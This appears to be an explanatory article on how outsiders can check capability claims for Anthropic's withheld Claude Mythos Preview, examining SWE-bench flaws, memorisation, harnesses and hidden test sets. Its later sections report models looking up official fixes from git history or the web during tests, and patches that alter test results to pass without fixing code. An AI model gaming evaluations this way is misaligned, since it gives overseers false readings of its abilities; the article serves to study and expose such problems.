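# How outsiders check whether a withheld AI model is more capable than its predecessor

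## What has to be shown, and why withholding a model makes it hard

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, usually publish test results when they release a new model. Within days, anyone with an account can try the model and rerun many of the tests. Occasionally a company publishes the results but withholds the model from the public, which makes it harder to check a claim that the model is more capable than its predecessor. Outsiders can still check a good deal, but how much depends on the kind of evidence and on who else has had access to the model.

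A prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for it, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a model. The *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks" over the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and announces that Anthropic will not make the new model generally available. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not making generally available. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February.

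Anthropic gave computer security as its main reason for withholding the model. In its tests the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers, and both attackers and defenders could use that skill. The company also said that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. In May, Anthropic security researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had been most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join these into complete attack chains.

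The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's decision to withhold the model with OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 in 2019. It saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in the decision, though it said the caution might be justified. Anthropic's motive does not settle whether its claim about the model is true, but outsiders have reason to want more than the company's word, because Anthropic profits from the claim and also decides who may test it.

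Anthropic gave partners the model through a programme for securing important software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only organisations on an initial allow-list could use the model on Amazon's cloud, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

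That makes some 200 organisations, but their scope for independent checking is limited. The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic picked them largely for the software they maintain. A bank that has the model to scan its own code has no clear permission to run a mathematics test on it.

### Three different claims

Such announcements conflate three claims: that the model can do a particular task, that it does the task better than its predecessor, and that no public model can do it.

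One good example is enough to show that a model can do something. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The flaw is real, and the OpenBSD maintainers have patched it, but outsiders have to take on trust that the model found it with as little help as Anthropic's researchers describe. The example also doesn't show how often the model succeeds at such tasks. The researchers ran it a thousand times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

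Showing that a model has improved requires measuring both it and its predecessor. Carlini and colleagues did this with Firefox, the web browser. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when they reran the experiment as a benchmark. They gave no such comparison for the OpenBSD flaw, so readers can't tell what Opus 4.6 would have found in a thousand runs of its own.

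The research organisation Epoch AI ran into this difficulty when it reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that the model is a clear advance at developing exploits, but leaves open how much it improved at discovering flaws. Companies reported many more flaws after April, but they were also spending far more on looking for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

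The claim that no public model can do something is the hardest of the three to establish. Anthropic came close to making it when it wrote that Mythos Preview had the highest scores "of any model yet developed" on a variety of coding tests. Somebody has to test every plausible public model and use each one well, because a failure may only mean that the tester used the model badly. One success by a public model refutes the claim, and the claim goes out of date as soon as a competitor releases something better. It can also fail without affecting the claim that the withheld model improved on its predecessor. If a rival's public model matched Mythos Preview tomorrow, the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would not change.

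### What makes a comparison of two models fair

Most claims that one model is more capable than another rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and two models' scores are comparable only if both were tested on the same tasks. Testers often run only part of a benchmark but report the score under the benchmark's name. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI once ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, because of trouble with its infrastructure.

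The tasks should also be equally new to both models. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model score by recall. If it raises both scores equally, the gap between them stays the same, but uneven contamination can distort the comparison. The newer model is more likely to benefit because its developer gathered the training data later, when more of the test had leaked onto the web. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, out of its report after finding a large fraction of the images in the training data.

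A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and memory during a test. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changed the result by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The test computer's resource limits can also affect the score, so Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, another coding benchmark, under six resource settings. A strict memory limit can stop a program during a brief spike in memory use, failing a model that would otherwise have passed.

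One task in Anthropic's own results for Mythos Preview is to make a piece of code called a kernel run as fast as possible. With the standard harness, Opus 4.6 reached a speedup of 190 times and Mythos Preview 399 times, so the new model looks twice as good. With an experimental harness, Opus 4.6 reached 427 times. The same table has no figure for Mythos Preview with that harness, which might well have raised its score too. Anyone who compared the best published number for each model would conclude that the older one was ahead.

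The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, similarly affects the comparison. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what the newest models can do, because they make better use of extra tokens. It argues for comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Unmatched budgets can hide a gap or create one. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than Opus 4.6 (86.9% versus 83.7%), but it used about a fifth as many tokens per task (about 226,000 versus 1.11 million).

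Models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, so a fair test repeats each task and treats both models' attempts alike. On a version of SWE-bench with images, Anthropic's five trials of Mythos Preview ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. Results depend even more on whether the test counts average success or any success across several attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If one model has p = 0.05 and another has p = 0.5, they are 45 percentage points apart on a single attempt. Given 50 attempts each, the weaker model succeeds at least once about 92% of the time and the stronger one almost always, so the gap shrinks to about 8 points. Both gaps are correct but measure different things, and a developer can publish either one.

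Equal effort is the condition outsiders find hardest to verify. If a team spends weeks adjusting prompts and tools for its new model and an afternoon on the old one, part of the measured gap will come from that extra work rather than from the model's ability. To make its comparisons fairer, Anthropic reran Opus 4.6 on the affected tests after noticing a fault that had cut some models' working memory to a fifth of its proper size, and it rescored all earlier models on its image tests after changing the tools and the grader. It also reported that the new model's advantage was less clear to people who worked with it interactively than to those who left it alone on long tasks, so the size of the gap depends partly on which way of working the testers optimize for.

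Finally, both sides need to know which version of the model they are discussing. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and checkpoints under the same name can differ in capability. Epoch AI traced part of the public disagreement over Mythos Preview to this difference, and people who disagreed were sometimes both right about the version they meant. Some testers had measured an early checkpoint, which was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks, while the partners received a much stronger version in April.

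There are no settled rules for all this. The US standards agency NIST took comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, a week before Anthropic's announcement, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The lack of rules matters less when a model is released, because anyone who distrusts a score can run both models under their own conditions. When the developer withholds the new model, outsiders can rerun only the predecessor, so they can check whether the developer understated the old model's performance but not whether it overstated the new one's.

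### Five questions about independence

Whether a test counts as "independent" is rarely a matter of yes or no. An outside body may do one part of the work and the developer the rest, so it helps to ask about the parts separately:

1. Who chose the tasks? A developer that selects tests after seeing the scores can drop those on which the new model gained little.
2. Who ran the model? Whoever runs it sets the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts and the checkpoint.
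3. Who scored the results? A program either crashes or it doesn't, but a mathematical proof needs a judge. For its test on olympiad problems Anthropic used a panel of three models, of which one was Opus 4.6 and one was Mythos Preview itself, and counted the lowest score that any of them gave.
4. Who could stop publication? If the developer has a veto, readers see only the reports that it did not mind.
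5. Who can repeat the test? This takes the tasks and the settings as well as the model.

Suppose a company withholds model B and claims that it solves logic puzzles far better than model A, which is public. A university department writes 100 new puzzles and keeps them secret until the test. The company's staff run both models on its own computers and send back the answers. The department marks them and finds that A got 40 right and B got 70. The company may block publication under the contract, but it is happy with the result and allows the department to publish it.

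Here outsiders chose the tasks and scored the answers, so contamination and generous marking are unlikely explanations for the gap. But the company ran both models. Its staff could have given B ten times A's token budget, and the answer sheets would still have looked ordinary to the department. The veto is also a problem, because if B had scored 43 the public might never have heard of the test. Outsiders can repeat only A's half of the test, once the department publishes the puzzles. If A reaches 65 with a better harness, they will have closed most of the 30-point gap without access to B.

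### Forms of withholding

How many of these questions outsiders can answer well depends on how the developer withholds the model. While the model is used only inside the company, outsiders can examine only what the company releases, such as a bug report or a proof. Such output can show that the model can do something, but it provides little evidence about the predecessor unless someone gives the predecessor the same problem.

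When a developer releases a model only to chosen partners, as with Mythos Preview in April, they use it on the developer's terms. A partner can report what the model did on the partner's own code. If the partner also ran the older model with similar effort, the report is evidence about whether the new model is more capable. Governments and specialist testers can provide better evidence if the developer gives them access to measure the model.

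Anthropic has since moved to a third arrangement, releasing a filtered version to the public. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has added safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Where the safeguards hardly interfere, the public can test something very close to the withheld model. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, for example, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic lists only Mythos results for cybersecurity and protein design, the areas that led it to restrict the model. The public can therefore check most of Anthropic's claims about the model's capabilities, but not the ones most relevant to the decision to restrict it. Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word, for now, that the two share one underlying model.

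A developer may also announce a model and then shelve it, as Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had done with GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders then have to rely on the developer's account and whatever earlier testers recorded. If the developer never releases the model, they won't be able to rerun those tests.

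## The developer's own scores on public benchmarks: SWE-bench and its variants

When a developer withholds a model, the first evidence outsiders get is usually the developer's own table of benchmark scores. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored much higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench, a family of tests in which a model repairs real software. Several groups have examined SWE-bench task by task, so it is a good example of how much outsiders can learn from studying a test when they can't run the model.

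### How a SWE-bench task works

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and consists of 2,294 problem reports that people filed on the code-sharing site GitHub about 12 open-source Python projects. The projects' developers had already resolved all of them. One report concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites, which needlessly queried its database when a login attempt came without a username. The developers fixed this with a short check that skips the query if the username or password is missing.

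A model taking the test goes through four steps:

1. The harness gives the model the text of the report and a copy of the project's code from just before the fix.
2. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code. Its edits make up a patch, a list of lines to remove and lines to add.
3. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in one group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the other group passed before and should still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.
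4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

The score is the percentage of tasks solved. The tests generally come from the developers' original fix, so they check for what those developers happened to do, which causes many of the problems described below.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 because some issue reports in the original SWE-bench were too vague and some tests rejected correct fixes. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, counted 161 of these that need a change of only one or two lines.

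Deng and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, designed SWE-bench Pro to be harder. Every task requires changing at least 10 lines of code, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files. People rewrote the problem reports, added a list of requirements and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests call. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public. Scale AI keeps the rest private, including 276 from the code of startups. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects whose licences restrict commercial reuse, hoping this would keep the code out of companies' training data. When they published the benchmark, the best model they tested solved 43.6% of the public tasks.

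### The published scores

Two other variants are Multilingual, with 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and Multimodal, whose problem reports include screenshots or design sketches. Anthropic gave scores for both models on all four, using the public part of Pro.

| Variant | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |
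| Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| Multimodal | 59.0% | 27.1% | 31.9 |

The Mythos Preview scores are averages over five trials at the highest reasoning effort. In the earlier system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported averages over 25 trials at the same effort for Verified and Multilingual. That card's section on SWE-bench doesn't cover Pro or Multimodal, so it doesn't explain how Anthropic obtained the older model's scores on the two variants with the widest gaps between the models.

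The harness, the software around the model, is also hard to identify. For SWE-bench Multimodal, Anthropic used an internal harness and reported removing one task that didn't work on its systems and some tests that failed at random. For the other three variants, the section on SWE-bench describes the model's settings but not the harness.

Anthropic published one check on how much prompting matters. It told Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times if possible, write its own tests first and look for the root cause. The model's SWE-bench Verified score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%, so a better prompt like this explains little of a 13-point gap.

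### Could the gap be luck?

A gap can arise by chance if one model happens to suit the particular tasks in the benchmark. To estimate how large such an accident could be, treat the 500 tasks in Verified as a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks. If each model attempted each task once, the standard error of the gap would be

√(0.939 × 0.061 / 500 + 0.808 × 0.192 / 500) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1 percentage points. The gap of 13.1 points is more than six times that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 17 points.

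This calculation probably overstates the error in two ways, because both models faced the same tasks and Anthropic averaged several trials. It understates the error in another way, because tasks from the same project are similar and so provide less information than unrelated ones. But even if the 500 tasks provided only as much information as 50 unrelated ones, the gap between the models would still be twice its standard error. Chance is an even poorer explanation for the gap on SWE-bench Pro, which is wider and based on more tasks.

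But the calculation assumes that passing the tests means solving the problem. Running more trials can't correct a faulty test, and it can't show whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it.

### Flawed tests and scores that look too high

In February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%).

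In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a model that writes a working function under another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a fix for three. OpenAI often saw models fix the described bug and fail on the other two.

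If 82 of the 500 tasks have such flaws, the other 418 (83.6%) have no known flaws. Opus 4.6 solved about 404 tasks in an average trial, fewer than 418. Mythos Preview solved about 470. Even if Mythos Preview solved all 418, it must also have passed about 52 of the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model.

One possible reason is memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, evidently because its training data covered later versions of the software.

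A model can also pass a flawed test without having seen the answers. It may choose the expected function name by luck or because the name follows the project's conventions, and a thorough model might fix all three SymPy bugs after noticing the other two in the code. Many flawed tests reject only some correct patches. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not consistently solve, so the selection may include tasks that o3 sometimes solved, and a model with a different coding style could do better on them. So 83.6% isn't a strict ceiling, and a score of 93.9% doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers.

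OpenAI also did not certify the other 362 tasks. It reviewed tasks that a model had trouble with, which is a good way to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too weak let incomplete fixes through, so they are more likely to be found in tasks that models pass.

The flaws matter for the comparison because nobody can tell from the two averages how many of the extra 66 tasks are flawed. If Opus 4.6 passed none of the flawed tasks and Mythos Preview solved all the sound ones, 52 of the 66 are flawed and only 14 are clear evidence of better programming. If Mythos Preview still solved all the sound tasks but Opus 4.6 passed 30 of the flawed ones, 44 of the 66 are sound. A list of the tasks each model solved would narrow this down, but the system card's sections on SWE-bench don't include one.

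### Pro turned out to have similar problems

In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew that advice in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

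Some tests in Pro are too strict, as in Verified, but others barely check the requested feature. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all the public tasks, while the reviewers who used agents did so in 4.1%. Mythos Preview's score of 77.8% is higher than the share of sound tasks, which is about 70%. That is less surprising on Pro because some of its broken tasks are easier than they should be.

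Dan, Da and colleagues published a repaired version of the benchmark in October, in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on it. Whenever one of them changed a flagged task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official fix had to solve the new version from the text alone. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, together about two thirds of the benchmark. This share isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because more than half of the repairs were to the grading scripts or the test environment, some of which had crashed or run out of memory.

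On the 642 tasks that remain, Anthropic's newer public model Opus 5 scored 99.4%. Dan and colleagues list results for 11 systems, but not for Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, so their results don't show how large the gap between those two models is on the repaired tasks.

### How Anthropic looked for memorised answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public code, so the answers are public too. Anthropic filters test material out of its training data, but it still saw signs of memorisation on Verified, Pro and Multilingual. In one task, Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own solution, then ended up with exactly the same helper functions as the original fix.

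To see whether memorization explained the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the original fix and estimate the probability that the patch was memorized. The model looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program checked separately for copied comments.

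If either check flagged a single attempt by any of the models, Anthropic marked the task as suspect for all of them. It then recalculated the scores without the suspect tasks at every level of strictness. At its reference setting, which removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points, leaving it at least 9.6 points ahead on Verified and 20.9 on Pro.

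Memorisation seems to have helped Mythos Preview somewhat. When Anthropic relaxed the filter and let more of the suspect tasks back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed roughly level. Anthropic considers this consistent with the new model having memorised some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own.

This method is reasonable, and removing tasks that any model may have memorised is cautious. But it looks for resemblance between patches, so it may miss a model that remembers one crucial fact, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`, and writes the rest itself. Outsiders also have to trust the auditing model, which belongs to the same family as the models under test. Anthropic had raised a related worry in the Opus 4.6 system card, where it said that, under time pressure, it had relied heavily on Opus 4.6 to debug the systems used to evaluate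 that model.

Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview improved on internal benchmarks that don't appear in any training data. If so, that is good evidence against memorisation, but outsiders have even less access to those tasks than to the model.

### Memory checks that need access to the model

If outsiders could query Mythos Preview, they could run their own check instead of relying on Anthropic's filter. For its February audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each Verified task. GPT-5 was given the task, the tests and the original fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details by varying its prompts. Another model judged how much new information the answers contained.

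All three models had memorized some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, named the right file and function for another task and quoted a code comment verbatim. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

A subtler check tests for memorisation without requiring the model to recite anything. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) give a model the beginning of a text from a dataset and ask for the next token, once with the text alone and once after showing the model related passages from the same dataset. The related passages tend to improve the model's guesses if the text is new to it, and to interfere with its recall if it has memorised the text.

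Lau and colleagues tested this method on 11 open models whose training data is known. It averaged 0.95 at ranking datasets a model was trained on above datasets it wasn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also tested it on commercial models with at most 3,200 queries per evaluation, but they call those results mainly exploratory.

A university department can run both checks if the model is public. Outsiders without access to Mythos Preview can only establish whether the answers were available for it to learn. *AgentSeal*, an audit tool, does this for SWE-bench Pro by searching public code and indexes for the tasks, tests and fixes. *AgentSeal* stresses that finding them there doesn't prove that any model memorised them. The search also can't show whether a new model memorised more than its predecessor.

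### Looking up the answer during the test

A model with no memory of a fix may still find it while taking the test. The fix is on GitHub, so a model with internet access can download it. It may also be in the copy of the project that comes with the task, within the git history, a record of the project's versions. In SWE-bench's official task files, this history continued past the task's starting point and included the fix. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, confirms the fault and warns that it can inflate scores.

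*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Pro's public task files also expose the later history, although Anthropic's system card describes Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage". Removing that history lowered Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6% and lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 3.3 points. VentureBeat reported that Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, found that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each cheated in more than 12% of the Pro runs it reviewed, often by reading the stored fix.

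There is evidence that newer models look up answers more often than older ones, which could inflate the gap between their scores. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 Pro runs by Opus 4.8, a later public model, for the coding-tool company Cursor. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, usually from the web. When Jain sealed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point. Cursor has an interest in the subject because it sells its own coding model, but that model's score fell even more, by 20.7 points.

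*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* reports a loss of almost seven points, which doesn't fit well with Jain's result for Opus 4.6. Different prompts may explain this, since Jain found that models tried to look up answers more often when told to keep working without stopping.

A model that looks up an answer might have found it unaided. Dan and colleagues caught a leading model copying the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. Copying therefore inflates the score much less than the rate of copying suggests, though losing 114 tasks out of 731 would lower it by more than 15 percentage points.

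Jain's numbers give a rough worst case for Mythos Preview. Suppose the models could access the history and the web when Anthropic ran Pro, and Mythos Preview gained as much from this as Opus 4.8 did, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing. The gap of 24.4 points would then shrink to 10 or 11, with Mythos Preview still ahead. This estimate may be far too pessimistic, because Anthropic may have blocked access to both, though the system card's sections on SWE-bench don't specify whether it did. Even if it didn't, its memorisation filter would probably have caught some of the copying, since a patch copied from GitHub looks much like one copied from memory.

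Models can also interfere with the scoring. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that SWE-bench runs its tests in the same environment as the submitted patch and accepts the reported results. A patch can alter those results and pass nearly every task without fixing anything. The original SWE-bench Pro harness had a related weakness, so Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a fresh environment and run the tests there. The public evidence doesn't suggest that Mythos Preview got its SWE-bench scores this way, though the scores alone can't rule it out.

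In late 2025, NIST pointed out in guidance on cheating in evaluations that such loopholes make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that stick to the intended task. NIST counts any solution that defeats the purpose of the test as cheating, even if the model broke no explicit rule, so a developer can't rule out cheating by saying that its model followed instructions.

Some developers tell readers more. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding-model company Poolside, states that the company removed the leaked history before testing. Poolside also screened all its runs for cheating, using an automated judge and a manual review, and found no significant cheating. Readers still have to take Poolside's word for this, but they know which precautions it claims to have taken.

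### What rerunning the predecessor adds

Outsiders have rerun Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, which helps show whether Anthropic understated the model's score. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), gives results for Opus 4.6 on the same 731 tasks, with the repositories' later history hidden and GitHub blocked. This paper and *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* together provide three outside measurements to compare with Anthropic's.

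| Who ran Opus 4.6 on Pro | Access to the answers | Score | Distance to Mythos Preview's 77.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not stated | 53.4% | 24.4 points |
| CAIS | History hidden, GitHub blocked | 56.7% | 21.1 points |
| *Dissecting model behavior* | History open | 57.5% | 20.3 points |
| *Dissecting model behavior* | History removed | 50.6% | 27.2 points |

Anthropic's figure lies in the middle of the outside results, so the company doesn't seem to have understated the old model's score by much. Even in the most favourable of these runs, Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points below Mythos Preview. A better harness might narrow the gap further, though it could also raise Mythos Preview's score. CAIS found that OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% with a plain command-line harness and 52.1% with OpenAI's own harness on the same tasks.

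For the new model, the public has only a score of 77.8% and a short description of the settings. Outsiders wrote the tasks and a program scored the answers, so Anthropic had little room to choose easy questions or grade generously. But Anthropic controlled the runs, and outsiders can't check whether the model had internet access or a specially tuned harness.

If Anthropic ran the tests as it describes, Mythos Preview is very probably better than Opus 4.6 at repairing software of this kind. Chance can't explain the gap, the memorisation filter removes only a small part of it, and on Pro the worst case for look-ups still leaves a lead of about 10 points. The size of the lead is uncertain, since flawed tests and look-ups could each account for many points. Anthropic could reduce that uncertainty without releasing the model by publishing the model's patches and the record of each run. Outsiders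 could then see which tasks the model solved, rerun the tests on its patches and search the records for copied answers.

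## Tests whose questions the developer does not see

Much of the doubt about SWE-bench scores arises because the answers are public, so a model may have memorised them or looked them up. An outside tester can avoid this by writing new questions and keeping them secret. Keeping them secret is easy with an open model, because the tester can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the test in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't give out the weights of their leading models, so the tester has to send the questions to the company's servers, where the company can read them.

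The company could instead hand over the weights, but anyone who copied them would have the whole model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which a developer gave outsiders an unprotected copy of a leading model to keep a benchmark secret. In practice, the tester nearly always risks exposing its questions so that the developer doesn't have to risk its model.

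Leaked questions can favour the newer of two models even if nobody cheats. If the company's logs of a test end up in the training data for its next model, only that model will have been trained on the questions when the tester repeats the test. The tester can avoid this by giving both models new questions at the same time.

### Why both sides want secrecy

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the dilemma as a mutual privacy problem. By their definition, there is a privacy problem if the evaluator needs information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and the problem is mutual if the owner also needs information that the evaluator wants to keep private.

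The owner keeps the weights, the training methods and sometimes the exact version under test secret, though the evaluator needs to know the version to interpret the result. The evaluator keeps the questions secret, and perhaps the scoring method. The owner may not need to see the questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The obvious way to get it is to watch what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions.

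Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised an official test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the emission controls worked. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. It could simply use a different version for the test.

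Letting the developer see more of a test may help evaluators. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather give evaluators more access and information than let developers see the test. A developer that helps only with tests of the new model can also widen the measured gap between that model and its predecessor.

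According to the paper, evaluators also have little bargaining power. Developers submit to outside tests voluntarily, so they can walk away from an evaluator who asks for too much.

### Hidden questions and a promise not to keep them

Testers usually compromise by running a private test set through the developer's interface and having the developer promise not to keep the data. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, does this with commercial models. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

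ARC Prize divides its tasks into three sets. Anyone can practise on the public set. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the "semi-private" set, so called because the tasks pass through other companies' servers and may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set, which ARC Prize uses for its own competition.

Every company whose model ARC Prize tests on hidden tasks must agree to zero data retention, which means not storing the questions or answers. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify such a promise. As further defences, ARC Prize releases a new version of the test roughly once a year and monitors the difference between scores on the public and semi-private sets. If the usual difference shrinks, the hidden tasks may have leaked. This check is coarse, since ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points when it verifies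 outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3.

The arrangement is otherwise fairly independent. ARC Prize writes the games, runs the models through its own published software and decides when to publish. AI companies are among its donors, but under its policy they have no say over results and no early access to the hidden tasks. Outsiders can repeat the test on the public games and watch replays of a model's moves.

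The procedure suits public models better than withheld ones. ARC Prize mainly tests models that are commercially available and widely used. If it tests an unreleased model, its policy requires it to publish the result within 30 days of the model's public release, so there is no deadline if the developer never releases the model.

The compromise also fails if the developer won't make the promise. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer if they became part of a safety investigation. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the hidden tasks. On 3 September the programmer Simon Willison noted that Fable 5 still had no published result on ARC-AGI-3.

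By then, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* had reported that the company was changing course after business customers objected. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which covers models up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still lists the 30-day retention rule for them unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. The rule applies to Anthropic's most capable models, while customers could keep using older ones without retention. A tester who wanted to keep questions secret could therefore test the predecessor on acceptable terms but not its successor.

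### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and published the results on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, both on the semi-private games. The questions were equally hidden in both cases, so secrecy can't explain the difference.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed to manage long conversations. For Astra, these features preserve the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. When the conversation gets too long, they also compress the earlier part instead of cutting it off. OpenAI calls this compression "compaction".

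OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July, when its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game from scratch each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

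| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Apparently semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
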